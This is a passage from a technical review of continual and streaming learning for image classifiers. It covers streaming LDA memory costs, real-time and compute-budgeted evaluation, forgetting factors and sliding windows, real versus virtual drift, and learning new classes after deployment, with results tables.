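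The approximation also makes the ridge penalty harder to choose. $F$ drops some directions that the class sums still contain, and a small penalty greatly amplifies them. On the bird data, choosing the penalty on held-out data in the usual way gave 88.7% accuracy. Voss and colleagues raised this to 91.9% by compressing the statistics more heavily during validation, which made the problem visible there.

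The saving of about 90% applies only to the classifier's statistics. The vision transformer that supplies the features has about 86 million weights, which take roughly 330 MiB. Total memory therefore falls by about half, unless several classifiers share the same network.

### Streams that do not wait

In most experiments, the next data arrive only after the learner has finished training. Ghunaim, Bibi and colleagues (2023) instead fixed the arrival rate in *Real-Time Evaluation in Online Continual Learning*. The learner must predict the labels of every batch as it arrives, and then receives the true labels for training. If training takes longer than the gap between batches, the learner keeps predicting with its old weights and skips training on the batches it has no time to learn.

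They measured each method's cost relative to plain replay, which they assumed could just keep up with the stream. A method with cost 3 can train on only one batch in three:

| Method | Relative training cost |
|---|---|
| Plain replay, ER-ACE | 1 |
| Learning without Forgetting (distillation) | 4/3 |
| Riemannian Walk (weight penalty) | 2 |
| MIR (selects which stored examples to replay) | 5/2 |
| PoLRS (trains three copies of the network) | 3 |
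| GSS (selects which examples to store) | 6 |

Ghunaim and colleagues compared methods on CLOC, a stream of 39 million photographs in chronological order, where the task was to predict which of 712 places each photograph came from. Plain replay of recent images beat every other method. It still won when they slowed the stream so that a method needing more computation could use every batch, and let plain replay use the extra time to train on more stored images.

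The new ranking reflects both the time limit and a different kind of stream. Skipped data can't fully explain it, because ER-ACE needs as much compute as plain replay and skipped no data. ER-ACE protects old classes from new ones, which helps when classes arrive in blocks. On CLOC, the same places keep recurring while their photographs change, so this protection may be of little use.

In *Computationally Budgeted Continual Learning*, Prabhu, Hammoud and colleagues (2023) let the learner store everything but gave it a fixed number of training steps each time new data arrived. In a stream of 2,000 ImageNet classes, it could typically train on a quarter to a half of its stored images at each stage. Sampling uniformly from the stored images beat all the specialised methods, by a wider margin when computation was more limited. Training just the output layer could match uniform sampling, but only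 with a strong pre-trained network.

They also argue that storage is rarely the real constraint on a server. They estimate that storing the CLEAR photographs costs at most six cents a month, while one training run on them costs about $100. SLDA's small memory use therefore matters less on a server than on a robot, but its low computation matters on both.

Ghunaim and colleagues did not test SLDA, but it would probably keep up easily. Classifying one image with ResNet-18 takes about 1.8 billion multiplications. Updating SLDA with the resulting feature vector takes under a million with the rank-one formula, so a device that can classify every image has time to learn from every image. DuoCL relies on the same property for its fast path. SLDA may still be inaccurate, though, because it weights the oldest and newest photographs equally.

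### Forgetting on purpose

Weighting all examples equally becomes a problem when a class changes, because a mean of many old examples moves slowly towards the class's new position.

A forgetting factor $\lambda$, slightly below 1, gives recent examples more weight. When an example $z$ of a class arrives, the learner first shrinks that class's sum and count:

$$s \leftarrow \lambda s + z, \qquad n \leftarrow \lambda n + 1, \qquad \mu = \frac{s}{n}.$$

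An example's weight then falls by a factor of $\lambda$ each time another one arrives. A sliding window instead averages only the most recent examples. The table below compares both methods with a plain mean. Its last column gives the number of examples whose plain mean would be equally noisy when the class is stable.

| Rule | New examples to move halfway | To move 90% | As noisy as an average of |
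|---|---|---|---|
| Plain mean after 1,000 examples | 1,000 | 9,000 | 1,000 |
| Forgetting factor 0.99 | 69 | 230 | 199 |
| Window of 200 examples | 100 | 180 | 200 |

The faster rules give the mean about five times the variance, even if nothing changes. They also lose old appearances that may return. After 1,000 examples of a class's new appearance, the old examples have less than a ten-thousandth of the weight under the forgetting factor and none in the window, whereas the plain mean still gives them half. The window also has to store feature vectors so that it can subtract them later, which takes about 410 megabytes for 1,000 classes and 512 features.

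The learner should shrink a class's totals only when that class appears. If it shrank every class's totals after each example, 1,000 pictures of cups would reduce the count for corkscrews from about 100 to 0.004. The corkscrew mean would not move, because the sum and the count shrink together. But the next corkscrew picture would almost completely replace that mean, so one odd picture could leave the class with a badly wrong mean.

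The shared covariance can't follow this rule because it is a single total over all classes. With a forgetting factor of 0.99, it would be estimated from too few examples for 512 features, and after a long run of cups it would describe only cups. A factor of 0.9999 would be safer but takes about 6,900 examples to adapt halfway. Either factor makes the final classifier depend on the order of the stream, so SLDA loses the property that protects it from forgetting.

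Forgetting factors and windows also fail for some changes of label. Suppose the robot's owner used to call some objects mugs and now calls them cups. The cup mean moves towards these objects, but the mug mean stays where they are because no new examples labelled "mug" arrive to change it. SLDA will keep classifying the objects as mugs until someone deletes that class. With a softmax head, each new cup example lowers the score for mugs, so the mechanism that causes catastrophic forgetting would correct the error.

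### New inputs and new labels

Cossu and colleagues tested how methods from two research fields handle different changes. Stream mining concentrates on adapting quickly to the current data, and continual learning on keeping old knowledge. The 2026 experiments used handwritten digits in two kinds of stream:

- In the first, the learner always had to say whether a digit was odd or even, but the digits arrived in pairs, one odd and one even. New inputs appeared while old labels stayed correct, which is called virtual drift.
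- In the second, all ten digits appeared throughout, but the learner had to answer five different questions, one after another. In varying order, they asked whether the digit was even, above 4, a multiple of three, prime (counting 1) or between 2 and 5. This is real drift.

The stream-mining method was an adaptive random forest, a group of decision trees with built-in detectors for drift. The others trained a small neural network with replay, with A-GEM or with no protection. After each change, Cossu and colleagues tested every learner on all the phases so far, using the labels that were correct at the time. They measured agreement by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect answers and 0 for chance:

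| Method | New digits, same question | Same digits, new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| A-GEM | 0.89 | 0.24 |
| Plain fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Adaptive random forest | 0.40 | 0.24 |

The first column shows ordinary forgetting, which replay nearly eliminated. No learner could have scored well in the second column, because the same image had different correct answers at different times and the learner was not told which question it was being tested on. If all digits are equally common, a learner that always answered the newest question perfectly would score about 0.22, so scores near 0.24 are what one would expect from learners that adapted well. Cossu and colleagues instead conclude from these scores that none of the methods could avoid forgetting under real drift.

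Accuracy on the current question is the better measure here. The random forest did best on it. Replay had great difficulty learning each new question because its stored images had outdated labels. SLDA was not in the comparison, but it would have had the same problem because its totals also give old and new labels equal weight.

Automatic drift detection can make a learner discard knowledge it still needs. In *MIST*, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) tested streaming decision trees on tables of measurements in which the classes arrived in sequence. Accuracy collapsed in trees that discard old structure when they detect drift, because each new class triggered the detectors as if the old classes were out of date. Turning off the detectors recovered much of the accuracy. A detector that monitors only rising errors can't distinguish a new class from a change in an existing one, but the learner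 should keep its old knowledge in the first case and replace it in the second.

The Gaussian classifiers also ran on these streams without a pre-trained network. Streaming QDA averaged 88.6% over ten datasets, compared with 83.2% for the best tree method. On eight artificial datasets, most designed with awkward class shapes, SLDA averaged only 71.8%, compared with 85.5% for QDA and 85.6% for the best tree. SLDA assumes that all classes have the same shape, which is evidently much riskier on raw measurements than on good image features.

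### Learning new classes after deployment

A deployed system also has to detect that an object is new and get a label for it. *Learning After Model Deployment* (2025) simulates this. The system starts with half the classes in a dataset and features from a frozen DINOv2 network. It measures the Mahalanobis distance from each incoming image to the known classes and asks for a label if the distance is too large. If the label is one of the new classes, the system updates that class's mean. The covariance stays fixed throughout.

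The original classes had at least 450 training images each. In the simulated stream, each class supplied another 50. Final accuracy over all classes was:

| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed covariance, learning in the stream | 96.7% | 85.3% | 81.7% |
| LDA on all the data at once | 97.0% | 85.7% | 81.9% |
| MIR, the best replay method on average | 95.6% | 81.2% | 80.6% |
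| Whole network, joint training | 93.2% | 89.7% | 85.9% |

Fixing the covariance barely reduced accuracy, which was within half a point of joint LDA's. Estimating a separate covariance for each new class lowered accuracy on CIFAR-100 to 82.9%, probably because 50 images are too few for a good estimate. When the new classes arrived in five groups instead of at random, average accuracy over the datasets fell from 87.9% to 87.4% for the fixed-covariance method and from 85.8% to 77.9% for MIR.

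The result again depended heavily on the features. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell to 62.6% with a smaller transformer whose pre-training left out ImageNet classes similar to those in the test. This was 9.8 points below joint training of the same network, while the gap for DINOv2 was 4.5 points.

The system treats a class as well learned after 30 labelled examples. Raising this limit to 50 improved accuracy by only 0.36 points, while keeping it at 30 reduced requests for labels by about a quarter. Detecting new objects was less reliable than classification. Its F-score, which penalises both missed objects and false alarms, was between 76% and 81%. The experimenters also chose the detection thresholds using results on the new classes, which a real system would not have in advance.

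The system never updates the means of its original classes, so it handles new classes but not real drift in the old ones. For example, it can learn a new kind of cup only if someone labels that kind as a new class.

The labels in this experiment came from the dataset, not from a person answering questions, and were always available at once. The other accuracy tests in this section also replay recorded data, and none measures how well a classifier worked in a robot or product in everyday use. Shah and colleagues call streaming LDA "proven" in deployments on small devices with up to 1,000 classes, but their own measurements are benchmarks. Companies may use such classifiers without publishing the results, so the lack of published results is weak evidence of how common they are.

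Real users would also mislabel some images. If a tenth of the images labelled "corkscrew" actually show bottle openers, the corkscrew mean ends up about a tenth of the way towards the bottle-opener mean. More examples with the same error rate will not move it back.
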